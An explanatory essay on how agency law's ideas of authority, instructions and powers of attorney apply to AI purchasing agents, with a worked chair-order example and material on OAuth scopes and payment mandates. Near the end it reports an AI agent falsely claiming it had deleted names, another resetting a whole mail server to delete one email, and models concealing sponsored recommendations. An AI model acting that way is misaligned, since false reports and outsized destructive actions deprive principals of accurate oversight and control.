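# Agency law on authority and instructions as a guide for AI agents

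## What agency law covers and the terms it uses

Agency law is the branch of the common law that applies when one person acts for another. Its rules determine what the agent may do, how the agent should interpret instructions, and who is bound by the resulting contracts. It covers an employee who orders stock, a lawyer who settles a client's claim, and a broker who buys shares for a customer. Companies could hardly trade without it, because a corporation can act only through others. As Westbrook (2024) points out in *From Fidelity to Precarity*, corporations have traditionally signed their contracts through human agents.

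Firms have begun to hand some of this work to software. Suppose a firm gives its AI purchasing agent an ordinary order: "Replace our 20 office chairs, up to $6,000, delivered by 30 June." The order leaves several questions open. The best chairs on offer might cost $5,900, plus $250 for delivery. May the agent pay for delivery, and does the charge count towards the $6,000? The firm's current chairs may be out of production. May the agent choose a different kind? A seller may offer a three-year maintenance contract at the checkout that keeps the total within $6,000. May the agent sign it? A human buyer would face the same questions, and courts have been answering them for well over a century.

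### AI agents and how they receive instructions

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as buying, sending or deleting things. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists browsing the internet, making purchases and booking travel among the tasks these systems perform with little human oversight.

Instructions reach an AI agent by three routes. The developer builds the agent and trains its underlying model, which leaves the model with settled tendencies, such as refusing certain requests. The deployer puts the agent into service and writes a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before any particular task. The user then types a request. One party may fill two or all three of these roles. A firm that rents a ready-made purchasing agent may be only its user, while a firm that sets one up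 for its own staff is also the deployer. In the chair order, the twelve words are the only instructions certain to come from the firm itself.

Permission, by contrast, is what a computer system technically lets an AI agent do. If the firm had saved a company card with a $20,000 limit in the purchasing system, the software could spend $20,000 even though nobody at the firm had told it to.

Both lawyers and computer scientists have long dealt with instructions that leave things out. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find that both disciplines have developed ways of getting an agent to do what its principal wants and no more, but that the technical idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify problems with AI agents, including discretion, loyalty and the gap between what the agent knows and what its principal knows. He doubts,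 however, that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) will work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. This doubt about how to make an agent behave leaves open whether the legal rules describe good behaviour correctly. A firm could use such a description even if it cannot enforce the rules against its software in court.

The word "agent" means different things in economics, law and computing. Economists apply it to almost anyone who performs a service for someone else and has some decisions to make in doing so. Lawyers use it only for people who represent someone else in dealings that have legal consequences. DeMott's *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* distinguishes these two uses. A decorator who repaints the office and picks the brand of paint is an agent to an economist but usually not to a lawyer. "AI agent" is a computing term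 and implies no legal status. Whether software can be an agent in law is a separate question.

### Where the rules come from

The main American text on agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). The institute, founded in 1923, is a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics who try to bring some order to the common law, which fifty state court systems develop separately. A Restatement is laid out like a code, in numbered sections that each give a short rule followed by commentary and examples. But no legislature enacted it, and judges can choose whether to follow it.

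Westbrook describes the third edition of the Restatement of Agency as widely followed, although several states prefer the second edition, from 1958, for deciding when an employee is acting within the scope of the job. Seven states have put many of the general rules of agency law into statutes. DeMott, who led the drafting of the third edition, reports that courts in those states often reach the same results as courts applying the common law.

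English agency law is older than its American counterpart. English judges work from decided cases and one dominant treatise, *Bowstead & Reynolds on Agency*, whereas American lawyers have had three successive Restatements. DeMott and Tan (2025) compare the two traditions in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* and treat them as one subject. Agency rules may vary less between common-law countries than the rules in most other fields, so an English judgment can often explain an American rule. The vocabulary differs slightly. English judges often write "ostensible authority" where Americans write "apparent authority".

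Civil-law systems, which rest on codes, instead treat the agent's power to bind the principal to outsiders as separate from the relationship between principal and agent. German law is the clearest case. It treats the grant of power and the contract under which the representative works as separate legal acts, so a limit in the contract does not automatically narrow the power.

### The elements of agency

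Section 1.01 of the Restatement defines agency as a "fiduciary relationship", which means that the agent owes the principal loyalty. It arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person's acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the other, the agent, agrees to do so. A relationship that lacks any of these elements may be a contract, a friendship or a trust, but DeMott (2015) insists in *Defining agency and its scope* that it is not agency. The third party is the outsider the agent deals with. In the chair order, the firm is the principal and whoever sells the chairs is the third party.

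Both the principal and the agent must assent. The principal does so through a manifestation, the legal term for words or conduct that show what a person wants or permits. Little formality is necessary. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for juries in American federal courts, allows for an oral agreement and an unpaid agent. Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, part of a free online law textbook, gives an example in which no agency forms because only one side assents. A person sees a shop's newspaper advertisement for staff, walks in and starts helping customers without having spoken to the owner. The newcomer is willing, but the owner has only invited applications.

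The label the parties choose does not determine whether their relationship is an agency. DeMott explains that if a contract gives one party the job of representing the other under the other's control, the relationship is an agency even if a clause says it is not.

The second element is that the agent acts on the principal's behalf. The same person can do this in one transaction and not in the next. A stockbroker who buys shares on a client's order is the client's agent. But if the broker also lent the client the money and sells the shares when they no longer cover the loan, it is acting for itself, as a creditor. If the account agreement allowed the sale, the client cannot challenge it as disloyalty by an agent. The chair seller likewise acts on its own account. It supplies what the firm wants but owes the firm no loyalty in setting the price.

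Control, the last element, most clearly distinguishes agency from other relationships of trust. A principal can give new instructions while the work is under way and can withdraw the agent's authority entirely, even if doing so breaks a contract between them. If the firm writes on the second day that the ceiling is now $5,000, the agent must keep to the new ceiling.

The United States Supreme Court relied on the principal's control over the agent, and on the agent's duty of loyalty, in *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013). California's voters had approved a state constitutional amendment that ended same-sex couples' right to marry. A federal court struck it down, and the state's officials declined to appeal. The amendment's sponsors tried to appeal instead, arguing that they were agents of the state. The Court disagreed because the sponsors chose their own arguments, nobody could review or overrule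 their choices, and they owed the people of California no duty of loyalty. DeMott uses the case to show how much can depend on the definition of agency. Without a principal who could direct them, the sponsors were not agents and had no right to appeal.

### Actual and apparent authority

What an agent may do depends on his or her authority, which comes in two main forms. The forms are easiest to tell apart if we replace the software in the chair order with a human buyer.

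Actual authority arises from dealings between the principal and the agent. Under § 2.01, an agent has it if, at the time of acting, the agent "reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's manifestations", that the principal wants the act done. So the agent must hold the belief, the belief must be reasonable, and it must rest on something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* illustrates the last two conditions with an assistant in a bicycle shop. The owner asks for a cup of coffee, and the assistant buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the owner's account. Nobody could reasonably take the request to mean that. In a second version, the assistant reads in a trade magazine that shop owners like their assistants to fetch coffee, and charges a $5 cup to the owner. The assistant's belief may be right, but it came from the magazine, not the owner. Actual authority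 is probably missing in both cases.

Actual authority is express if the principal stated it explicitly, and implied if it follows from the task, custom or past dealings. The chair buyer has express authority to buy 20 chairs, but any authority to pay for delivery would have to be implied.

Under § 2.03, an agent has apparent authority to bind the principal when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is "traceable to the principal's manifestations". The agent's own belief does not matter. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) gives the example of a petrol station owner, Richard, who has told his employee Paul to sell petrol and nothing else from the shop. On his way out, Richard tells a customer, "Paul can help you with anything you need." If Paul then sells her two air fresheners, the sale probably binds Richard, because she heard Richard's remark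 and not his private instruction. A sale of the station and its land probably would not bind him, because no reasonable customer would think the remark covered that.

An agent cannot create apparent authority alone. In the same set of examples, a stranger buys the station's uniform online, walks in wearing it and sells air fresheners. The customer's mistake is reasonable, but Richard did nothing to cause it. English law has the same rule. In 2019 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council (JCPC), the London court that hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries and British territories, held that judges have "rightly resisted the notion that an agent can clothe himself with authority".

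An agent can have both kinds of authority or only one. Suppose the firm told Seller A, "Our buyer handles our furniture orders," but did not mention the $6,000. Seller B has never heard of the firm or its buyer.

| | Apparent authority present | Apparent authority absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual authority present** | The buyer orders 20 chairs from Seller A for $5,700, delivery included, to arrive on 20 June. The contract binds the firm. | The buyer places the same order with Seller B. The contract binds the firm, though B may struggle to prove that the buyer had authority. |
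| **Actual authority absent** | The buyer orders 20 chairs from Seller A for $7,500. The contract binds the firm, which has a complaint against the buyer. | The buyer orders 20 desks from Seller B, which has only the buyer's word that the firm wants them. The contract does not bind the firm unless the firm later accepts it. |

Sellers rely on apparent authority even when the agent has done nothing wrong, as in the top right cell, because actual authority can be hard for them to prove. DeMott and Tan observe that the facts that would prove it lie in conversations between principal and agent, which a third party often has no access to.

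Courts have most often confused the two ideas in cases that belong in the bottom left cell. In *Hambro v Burnand* (1904), Burnand had authority to issue guarantee policies in the names of several other underwriters. He used it to insure lenders against the default of a company that he knew to be insolvent and in which he had a hidden stake. The English Court of Appeal held the other underwriters to the policy, reasoning that business would be impossible if everyone had to look into an agent's motives. More than a century later, in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, the UK Supreme Court accepted the result only on a different ground. It reasoned that Burnand had no actual authority, because no one could reasonably have understood the underwriters to be authorizing policies written dishonestly for his own benefit. The lenders could still hold the underwriters to the policy because the underwriters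 had put Burnand in a post that normally carries such a power, and the lenders had no reason to be suspicious. On this view, the needs of commerce are a good reason to protect the outsider, but they are not evidence of what the principal agreed to.

### The agent's two basic duties

Under § 8.09 of the Restatement, an agent must act only within the scope of its actual authority. It must also follow all lawful instructions from the principal, and from people the principal designates, about its actions on the principal's behalf.

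The agent owes both duties to the principal, so apparent authority is no defence to a breach of either. The buyer who spends $7,500 with Seller A has broken the first duty, even though Seller A can insist on payment. An agent can also break the second duty without breaking the first. If the firm had told its buyer to send every invoice to the accounts department, and the buyer bought the right chairs at the right price but didn't send the invoice, the purchase would be within the buyer's authority, but failing to send the invoice would breach the second duty.

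## Whether an AI agent is an agent in law

The buyer who overspent with Seller A was a person. If software places the order instead, one question is whether a court would treat the AI agent as an agent in law, with the firm as its principal. A separate question is whether the rules of agency are a good standard for designing an AI agent and judging what it did. A firm can hold its software to those rules however a court would classify it, though the shared word "agent" makes the two questions easy to confuse.

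### The case against legal status

Under comment e to § 1.04 of the 2006 Restatement, quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent. The comment describes programs as "at present" only "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An instrumentality is a tool, so a firm that orders chairs through a program has legally ordered them itself. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, compared such software in a 2006 article to "a typewriter, a calculator, or a fax machine".

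DeMott gives the same answer twenty years later in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency* (2026). According to *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of the article by the contract scholar Eliza Mik (2026), DeMott calls such software "an instrumentality", which a developer makes and a user puts to work. She holds that it is not the agent in law of either, even if it can work unsupervised.

As Mik summarizes it, software cannot be an agent in law because it does not meet the definition of agency. Agency is a relationship between two persons, and software is not a person. The relationship also requires continuing consent, which software cannot give. An agent is liable for losses it causes to its principal or to third parties, so it must have its own assets, and software has none. Mik adds that legal personality is granted by a legislature, and that a program does not acquire it by becoming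 complex enough or being able to pass for a human in conversation.

That last point affects how to read "at present" in the Restatement. Kolt takes the words to mean that the rule could change as technology advances. He also observes that the drafters cited one article in support and left out earlier scholarship on the other side. But if only a legislature can grant legal personality, removing this obstacle would take a statute, however much the software improves.

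Even a statute making AI agents legal persons might achieve little. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulating AI agents. She points out that the law has recognized nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body), the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment), the modern company and rivers. All of them act through human officeholders, whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent acts without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human who answers for it. If a legislature made the chair-buying software a person and did nothing else, a seller could sue the software, but it would have no money and there would be nobody to question in court.

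### What the firm would be taken to know

DeMott also warns about what would follow if courts accepted AI agents as agents in law. Under the rule of imputed knowledge, agency law treats a principal as having notice of facts that the agent knows, provided the facts are material to the agent's duties. If a firm's human buyer learns that a chair has a faulty gas lift and orders twenty anyway, the firm cannot later claim that it didn't know about the fault. The rule helps outsiders, who would otherwise struggle to prove what a company knew.

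An AI agent may take in more information than a human agent would. An AI purchasing agent might load several thousand customer reviews while filling the order, including one that mentions the gas lift. A human buyer would never have opened most of them. On Mik's account, the law could treat developers and deployers as knowing all material information that the system had available, processed or inferred, and perhaps whatever it could reasonably have inferred.

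DeMott sees an advantage here as well, because the rule could "simplify litigation" over systems whose workings are opaque. Mik is more cautious, because courts developed the doctrine for knowledge in human heads. Extracting what a neural network holds in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is technically difficult, and people can argue endlessly about whether software "knows" anything. Kolt finds the same difficulty with the agent's duty to tell its principal relevant facts, because what an AI agent knows and whether it reports that accurately are still open scientific questions.

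The difficulty is greatest for what a model learned in training. By contrast, if the firm kept a log of the chair order, it could show that the agent had opened the page with the bad review, which is better evidence than there usually is of what a human buyer has read. A court could limit imputed knowledge to material logged in this way. The firm would still be held responsible for knowing what was in thousands of reviews that no employee had seen, so much of DeMott's warning would still apply.

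Mik accepts that parts of agency law, chiefly apparent authority, could apply to software by analogy. But she doubts that anyone needs the analogy, since the user of a tool is liable for it anyway, and customers may not see the software as separate from the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, for example, a Canadian tribunal treated the airline's chatbot as part of its website.

### The case for treating software as an agent

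Samir Chopra and Laurence White made the fullest case for treating AI agents as agents in law in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). As Kolt reports, they suggest that the law could regard AI agents as "constructive agents". Lawyers call something "constructive" when the law treats it as meeting a definition that it does not strictly meet. On this approach, the absence of consent would not necessarily rule out an agency relationship. Kolt also draws on their book for the idea that agency might be a matter of degree, so that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

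The best argument for this view is that agency law already has rules for the problems that autonomous software causes. Matthew Scherer (2018), whom Kolt quotes, observes that agency law expects agents to be intelligent, to choose how they do a task, and sometimes to act directly against instructions. The law needs no such rules for a tool like a typewriter, which makes no choices. John Fischer argued in 1997 that when someone uses a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike.

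Suppose the software orders 200 chairs instead of 20. If it is a tool, the firm has ordered 200 chairs and must rely on the law of mistake to get out of the order. If it is an agent, a court can examine what the firm authorized and what the seller could reasonably have believed. The firm might then escape an order that no sensible seller would have believed the firm had authorized, but it would still be bound by ordinary orders.

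Simon Chesterman (2021) argues that agency law is least useful in the cases that cause most concern, those in which a system has slipped beyond its user's control. A principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. A third party can at least pursue a human agent who oversteps, but has nobody to pursue when the agent is software. Shawn Bayern (2021) adds that agency law "needlessly complicates" the response to unexpected behaviour by algorithms. A legislature could close the gap Chesterman describes by making some person liable, but calling the software an agent would then add little.

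A less ambitious solution is to look for an agent among the companies involved. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of a paper by Inyoung Cheong and colleagues, does this with an invented literary agency, LitAI, which uses AI agents to pitch new authors to publishers. It treats LitAI as the author's agent, because LitAI can make agreements and bear liability, and the software as only LitAI's tool. By contrast, a traveller who asks an airline's own AI agent for a flight under $300 is at best a third party dealing with the airline.

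If the chair-buying firm hires a procurement company that works through software, that company may well be the firm's agent in law. If the firm runs the software itself, the software is a tool. If the firm types the order into the seller's shopping assistant, it is dealing with the other party to the sale. The same words typed into a similar screen could therefore carry quite different duties, and a procurement company could narrow its own duties further through its terms of service.

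American law has not settled who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, according to *Agentic AI Part II* by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The firm expects courts to apply existing frameworks, including agency law, product liability and contract. It thinks courts are unlikely to treat AI agents as independent legal actors, since software cannot pay damages or appear in court.

Proposals for reform differ in how much of agency law they would keep. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* favours updating agency law over time and creating a new kind of venue for disputes about AI agents. *Acting with AI* (2026) would continue to apply ordinary product law where a person merely uses a system as a tool. It would borrow the control test that courts apply to independent contractors where person and system plan together. The European Union's AI Act, like the Restatement, places duties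 on persons, with separate obligations for providers, deployers and distributors.

### How software can make a contract without being an agent

Software can bind a firm even if it is not the firm's agent in law. American legislatures dealt with this question long before the current AI agents existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for states to enact, and according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. Section 14 covers automated transactions. Its term "electronic agents" refers to automated programs and has nothing to do with the relationship in § 1.01 of the Restatement.

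The section has three rules. Under the first, in the version on the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* page, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did or the resulting terms. So if the firm's software places an order with the seller's automated checkout, the lack of a human at either end does not prevent a contract.

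The second rule says that a program and an individual can also form a contract, for instance when the individual freely does something that he or she has reason to know will make the program complete the deal. A salesperson might do this by clicking "accept" on an offer from the firm's software. The third rule leaves the terms of the contract to the substantive law that applies to it (Colorado's version is in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-71.3-114*).

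None of this requires the program to consent or be loyal, or anyone to control it. The section removes the objection that no human mind was involved in the contract, but other objections can still be raised. It provides no test for whether the firm wanted 200 chairs. Two other sections of the Act cover attribution (whose act an electronic record was) and errors.

The programs have also changed since 1999. Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that older software agents had a finite set of possible responses, which engineers could analyse when something went wrong. An agent built on a language model has no such finite set. A firm therefore needs both a rule that makes the agent's contracts possible and a way to specify which contracts the agent ought to make.

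### Agency law as a standard of conduct

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" and leaves aside its direct legal application. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platform to use, which customers to approach or which sales methods are acceptable. Computer scientists would recognize this as the alignment problem, which is how to get a system to pursue what people want when the stated goal leaves some of it out. A system given only a profit target may reach it by methods the user did not think to forbid.

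Agency law has a partial answer in the duty of loyalty, which spares the principal from writing down every prohibition because the agent may not exploit the gaps. But Kolt concedes that translating this duty into software is, on some level, the alignment problem. Agency law can describe the goal in more detail than "do what the user wants", but it supplies no method of training a model to reach it. Kolt also thinks loyalty to the user is not enough. He argues for AI agents that also respect society's interests, for better visibility into how companies build and run them, and for rules that divide liability among those companies and the users. Requiring respect for society's interests goes well beyond what the common law expects of an ordinary buyer.

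Desai and Riedl are more confident about the engineering. They treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet" and look for technical ways to meet it. Much of their argument relies on APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. An AI agent told to buy blueberries at no more than $4 a pint can do so only if the shop's systems accept its request, and those systems can reject requests that break the shop's rules. Limits built into the surrounding systems can therefore constrain software, much as fear of the consequences partly constrains a human agent.

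This is convincing for limits that a machine can check. If the firm's payment system refuses any charge that would take the total above $6,000, the agent cannot overspend, however badly it misreads the order. But no payment system can check whether a bar stool counts as an office chair. For such judgments, Desai and Riedl rely on training models to act in line with human values. They find that current practice lacks any equivalent of the fiduciary duties of loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and they want developers to add one.

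The Regulatory Review describes how a developer could use a system prompt the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) concludes that current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with "shadow principals", but she would keep and rework its existing tools.

Such steering already works. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a 2026 study by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models making commercial recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

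Cheong and colleagues are much more sceptical than Desai and Riedl. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, whereas trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents also fail to fulfil the duties agency law imposes on agents. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, when it had only removed them from a memory file and still had them in its working context. Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Liability also can't deter AI agents as it deters human ones, because they have no assets, reputation or freedom to lose.

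Desai and Riedl hold that engineers can require software to pass on information "with little room to disobey". That may be true of a receipt that the payment system sends automatically to the accounts department, but an agent's own report of its actions is less reliable, as the false report of a deletion shows.

The lack of consent is permanent unless the law changes its idea of consent, but the failures of care are findings about particular systems, and later systems may do better or worse. The failures also don't show that the standard is wrong. Anyone who calls the mail-server reset careless already has an idea of what a careful agent would have done, and agency law has developed such ideas in detail. Cheong and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that, for AI agents, a duty turns into a "design specification" that someone must encode in advance. Desai and Riedl use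 nearly the same term for what they want from agency law.

The remaining objection is that the analogy could mislead people. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that consumers who hear it may assume that the software owes them loyalty and that someone will be held responsible for a breach. DeMott also worries that selective borrowing will detach legal terms from the rules that give them meaning. A firm can guard against both risks by saying plainly which rules it has borrowed and who is responsible for upholding them.

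### What carries over

The test for actual authority depends partly on what the agent believed. Nobody can yet establish what an AI agent believes, so the test needs one adjustment for software. A reviewer can still apply the rest of it by working out what a reasonable person would have concluded from the instructions and other information the agent had. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), whom Kolt cites, defend a similar approach to liability, in which the law ascribes intentions to AI systems and holds their conduct to objective standards.

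A human buyer who privately knew that the firm no longer wanted the chairs would have no authority to order them, however clear the written order. When the buyer is software, a reviewer can catch the equivalent case only if the firm's change of mind appears in the messages or records that reached the agent.

| Part of agency law | Does it transfer to AI agents? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading authority from the principal's words and conduct | Yes | A reviewer can compare the act with the instructions and the information available, without knowing what the software "believed". |
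| Staying within authority and following lawful instructions | Yes, as a standard of conduct | The standard applies to what the agent did. Frequent failures are a reason to improve or restrict the agent. |
| The principal's right to change instructions or withdraw authority | Yes, if the system allows it | The firm does not need the software's agreement, but it does need a working way to update or stop it. |
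| Loyalty | In part | Developers can train for it and avoid hidden conflicts of interest, but an agent that put its user above every safety rule would be dangerous. |
| Reporting material facts to the principal | In part | Logs and automatic receipts can supply many facts. The model's own account may be wrong. |
| Imputed knowledge | Doubtful | The software may process far more than any person could read, and nobody can reliably establish what a model "knows". |
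| Consent to act as agent | No | Software cannot agree to the role or turn it down. Someone simply puts it into service. |
| Resignation | No | Resigning ends a relationship that the agent agreed to enter. Software can halt or refuse a step, but it has no such relationship to end. |
| Personal liability | No | Software has no assets to pay with, and the threat of a penalty does not deter it. |

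## Writing down what the agent may do

A firm that wants to hold its AI agent to the standards of agency law must first tell the agent what it may do. Under § 3.01 of the Restatement, a principal creates actual authority through words or conduct that the agent reasonably understands as consent to act on the principal's behalf. A principal can usually grant express authority orally, though some statutes require a signed document for particular transactions, such as sales of land.

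The manifestation has to reach the agent. If a finance director privately settles on a limit of $5,000, a buyer who has been told only that the limit is $6,000 may still spend $6,000. Similarly, a spending rule in the staff handbook does not guide an AI agent unless someone has loaded the handbook or copied the rule into the system prompt. A firm that skipped that step can't fairly blame the agent for breaking the rule.

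### The chair order as a full grant

The chair order doesn't cover delivery charges or maintenance contracts, so the agent has to infer its authority over them from what the order implies, as the next section discusses. A fuller grant of authority would settle some of these questions in advance. It should state the purpose, the permitted acts, the money limit, whom the agent may deal with, the time limit, and which acts need fresh approval.

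| Field | The chair order, rewritten |
|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Replace the firm's 20 office chairs with new ones suitable for a full day's work at a desk. |
| **Permitted acts** | Compare products, ask for quotes, place one order, pay for it and arrange delivery to the office. |
| **Money limit** | $6,000 in total, including tax and delivery. |
| **Counterparties** | Businesses that issue an invoice and accept orders placed by software. |
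| **Time limit** | Order by 20 June. The chairs must arrive by 30 June. |
| **Fresh approval needed** | Non-refundable orders, used chairs, any contract that continues after delivery, disposal of the old chairs, and handing the task to another service. |

Stating the purpose helps in cases that nobody foresaw, even though it may look redundant beside the permitted acts. For example, twenty folding chairs would satisfy every other line of the grant but would be too uncomfortable to sit on for eight hours.

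The original order set a deadline for the chairs but not for the agent, so it was unclear whether the agent should keep looking if it had found nothing by 30 June. A separate date for ordering removes the doubt and stops the agent from acting on the instruction weeks later, when the firm's needs may have changed.

A detailed grant takes time to write, and every act that needs approval interrupts someone. A firm that wants to approve everything gains little by having an agent buy the chairs. But most of these lines would be the same for desks or printers, so the firm could keep them in the system prompt as standing policy and write only the purpose, the sum and the dates for each task.

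### Powers of attorney

Lawyers have long written such grants as powers of attorney. In a power of attorney, a principal appoints an agent, who need not be a lawyer, and sets out what the agent may do. A general power covers most of the principal's affairs, and people often sign one in old age. A special power covers a single matter, such as signing the papers for a house sale while the owner is abroad. The rewritten chair order resembles a special power.

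Courts tend to read both kinds narrowly. In *Bryant, Powis & Bryant v La Banque du Peuple* (1893), a company had authorised its agent to make contracts for buying and selling goods and chartering ships, and to sign bills of exchange (written orders to pay) in connection with that business. The agent borrowed money in the company's name. The JCPC held that the power of attorney did not cover the loans. Anyone relying on such a document had to find the authority in it, either expressly or by necessary implication. Authority to borrow was not necessarily implied, because a company can trade in goods without borrowing.

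American courts have been especially strict about gifts. *Estate of Casey v. Commissioner* (1991) concerned a Virginia power of attorney that listed many kinds of transaction and added broad general words, but did not mention gifts. The federal appeals court refused to infer a power to give away the principal's property. Someone who signs a long, careful list would probably have included so serious an act.

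This reasoning depends on careful drafting. An omission is good evidence of what the principal wanted when a lawyer drafted the text over several pages, but much weaker evidence when the text is a hurried twelve-word message. An AI agent that read the chair order as strictly as a power of attorney would refuse to pay for delivery. Strict reading suits a detailed grant, or an act that could do serious damage, but it is a poor general rule for everyday instructions.

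### Acts that need an express grant

The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute that more than half of the American states have enacted, takes a similar approach. It makes ordinary powers easy to grant. A principal can write "real property", for instance, and the Act supplies a long description of what an agent may do with land. But § 201(a) sets apart certain acts, which lawyers sometimes call "hot powers". The agent may do them only if the document expressly grants the authority:

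- creating, amending, revoking or terminating a trust during the principal's lifetime
- making a gift
- creating or changing rights of survivorship, which pass jointly owned property to the surviving owner
- creating or changing a beneficiary designation, such as the name on a life insurance policy
- delegating the agent's authority to someone else
- waiving the principal's right to benefit from a joint and survivor annuity
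- exercising fiduciary powers that the principal is able to delegate
- disclaiming property, which the model text offers to states as an optional item.

A grant of authority to do everything the principal could do does not include these acts. To authorize any of them on the Act's standard form, the principal must initial each one separately, under a warning that doing so could greatly reduce the principal's property or change who receives it at death.

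Unless the document provides otherwise, the Act keeps some limits in place even after an express grant. It caps a general power to make gifts by reference to the annual federal gift tax exclusion. It also bars an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant from using these powers to give himself or herself an interest in the principal's property.

An AI agent that buys office supplies will never change a life insurance policy, but the same reasons apply to other acts. The listed acts can do great harm, are often hard to undo, and are rarely necessary for routine business. A similar list for AI agents would include:

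- giving away money, or sending confidential information outside the firm
- deleting records that the firm cannot restore
- borrowing, or agreeing to payments that renew automatically
- waiving the firm's legal claims
- publishing something in the firm's name
- changing passwords, access rights or the agent's own spending limit
- passing the task, or the credentials for it, to another agent.

As a counterpart to the rule against self-benefit, an AI agent should also need express authority to buy from its developer or from a company that pays the developer for sales.

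Some tasks require acts on this list. An agent that clears out old files, for example, has to delete them. The firm can authorize the deletion, but it should name the files or folders, because "do whatever you need to" is the kind of general grant that the Act treats as insufficient.

### Why permission is wider than authority

Gaps like the one between the firm's $20,000 card and its $6,000 order are common because people usually set permissions once for a whole system but give new instructions for each task. The card has to cover the largest purchase the firm expects to make in a month. Permissions also describe types of operation, such as "place orders" or "send email", but not the reasons for them.

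An employee with a key to the stockroom can walk out with a laptop, but nobody would say that the key authorized it. An AI agent should likewise treat a working password as evidence only that an action is possible. Granting access can sometimes be part of the principal's manifestation, as when a manager sets up a new card and tells the agent that it is for the chairs. The manager's words then determine what the agent may use the card for.

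The firm's payment system may also reject an order that the firm has authorized. The agent's authority to buy chairs does not include authority to bypass the firm's controls, so it should report the rejection rather than look for another card.

### Scopes, delegation tokens and payment mandates

Engineers can narrow the gap by tying permissions more closely to a task. The most common method is OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. Suppose the agent needs the firm's supplier list, which is stored with an online accounting service:

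1. The agent's software sends an administrator at the firm to the accounting service's own login page.
2. The administrator logs in there and sees which scopes the software has requested. A scope is a category of access, such as "read supplier records".
3. If the administrator approves, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that the software attaches to its later requests.
4. The service checks the token each time and refuses requests outside its scopes.

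The agent never receives the administrator's password. The token can also expire after an hour or so, which limits how long a thief could use a copy. But a scope such as "create orders" would permit an order for 200 chairs as well as one for 20. *Rich Authorization Requests*, a 2023 extension from the Internet Engineering Task Force, allows more detailed permissions, including a payment of a stated amount to a named payee.

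An outsider still cannot tell from an ordinary access token which AI agent is acting, for whom and within what limits. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues propose a way to supply this information that builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the AI agent and describes its relevant properties, and a delegation token links the two and records what the user has authorized and for how long. They also propose translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit.

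With such tokens, a chair seller could check that the firm had delegated the purchase before accepting an order. But the seller would have to support the scheme, and the firm might not want to reveal everything in its grant, because a seller that knows the agent can spend $6,000 has little reason to quote $5,000.

Google's *Agent Payments Protocol*, first published in September 2025, applies a similar idea to purchases. It uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed records. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a mandate and whether its contents have changed since. A user who is present at checkout signs a cart mandate for specific goods at a specific price, while a user who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance. In the first published version, an intent mandate described the purchase in ordinary language and had fields for permitted merchants, particular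 products, refundability, an expiry date and whether the user must confirm the final cart. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent was involved.

The fields closely resemble the grant in the table. A signed mandate would give a seller strong evidence of the authority the firm granted. But the signature proves only that the firm approved the description "20 chairs suitable for a full day's work", so somebody still has to decide whether the chairs in the cart fit it.

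### Whether software can restrain an agent better than law

Desai and Riedl claim that modern software architecture deals with several of agency law's concerns in ways "arguably stronger than" the law's discipline of a human agent. They rely particularly on a server's ability to refuse the requests it receives from an agent.

They are right about some limits, because the law mostly works after the event. A firm whose buyer has overspent must discover the overspending, prove it and recover the money from someone who may not have it. A payment server that blocks the charge prevents the loss.

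The comparison is a little unfair to the law, though, because a firm can put the same cap on a human buyer's card, and the cap restrains a person as well as software. Software does have the advantage that more of its actions pass through systems where someone could place a limit, whereas a human buyer can promise a seller next month's business over lunch.

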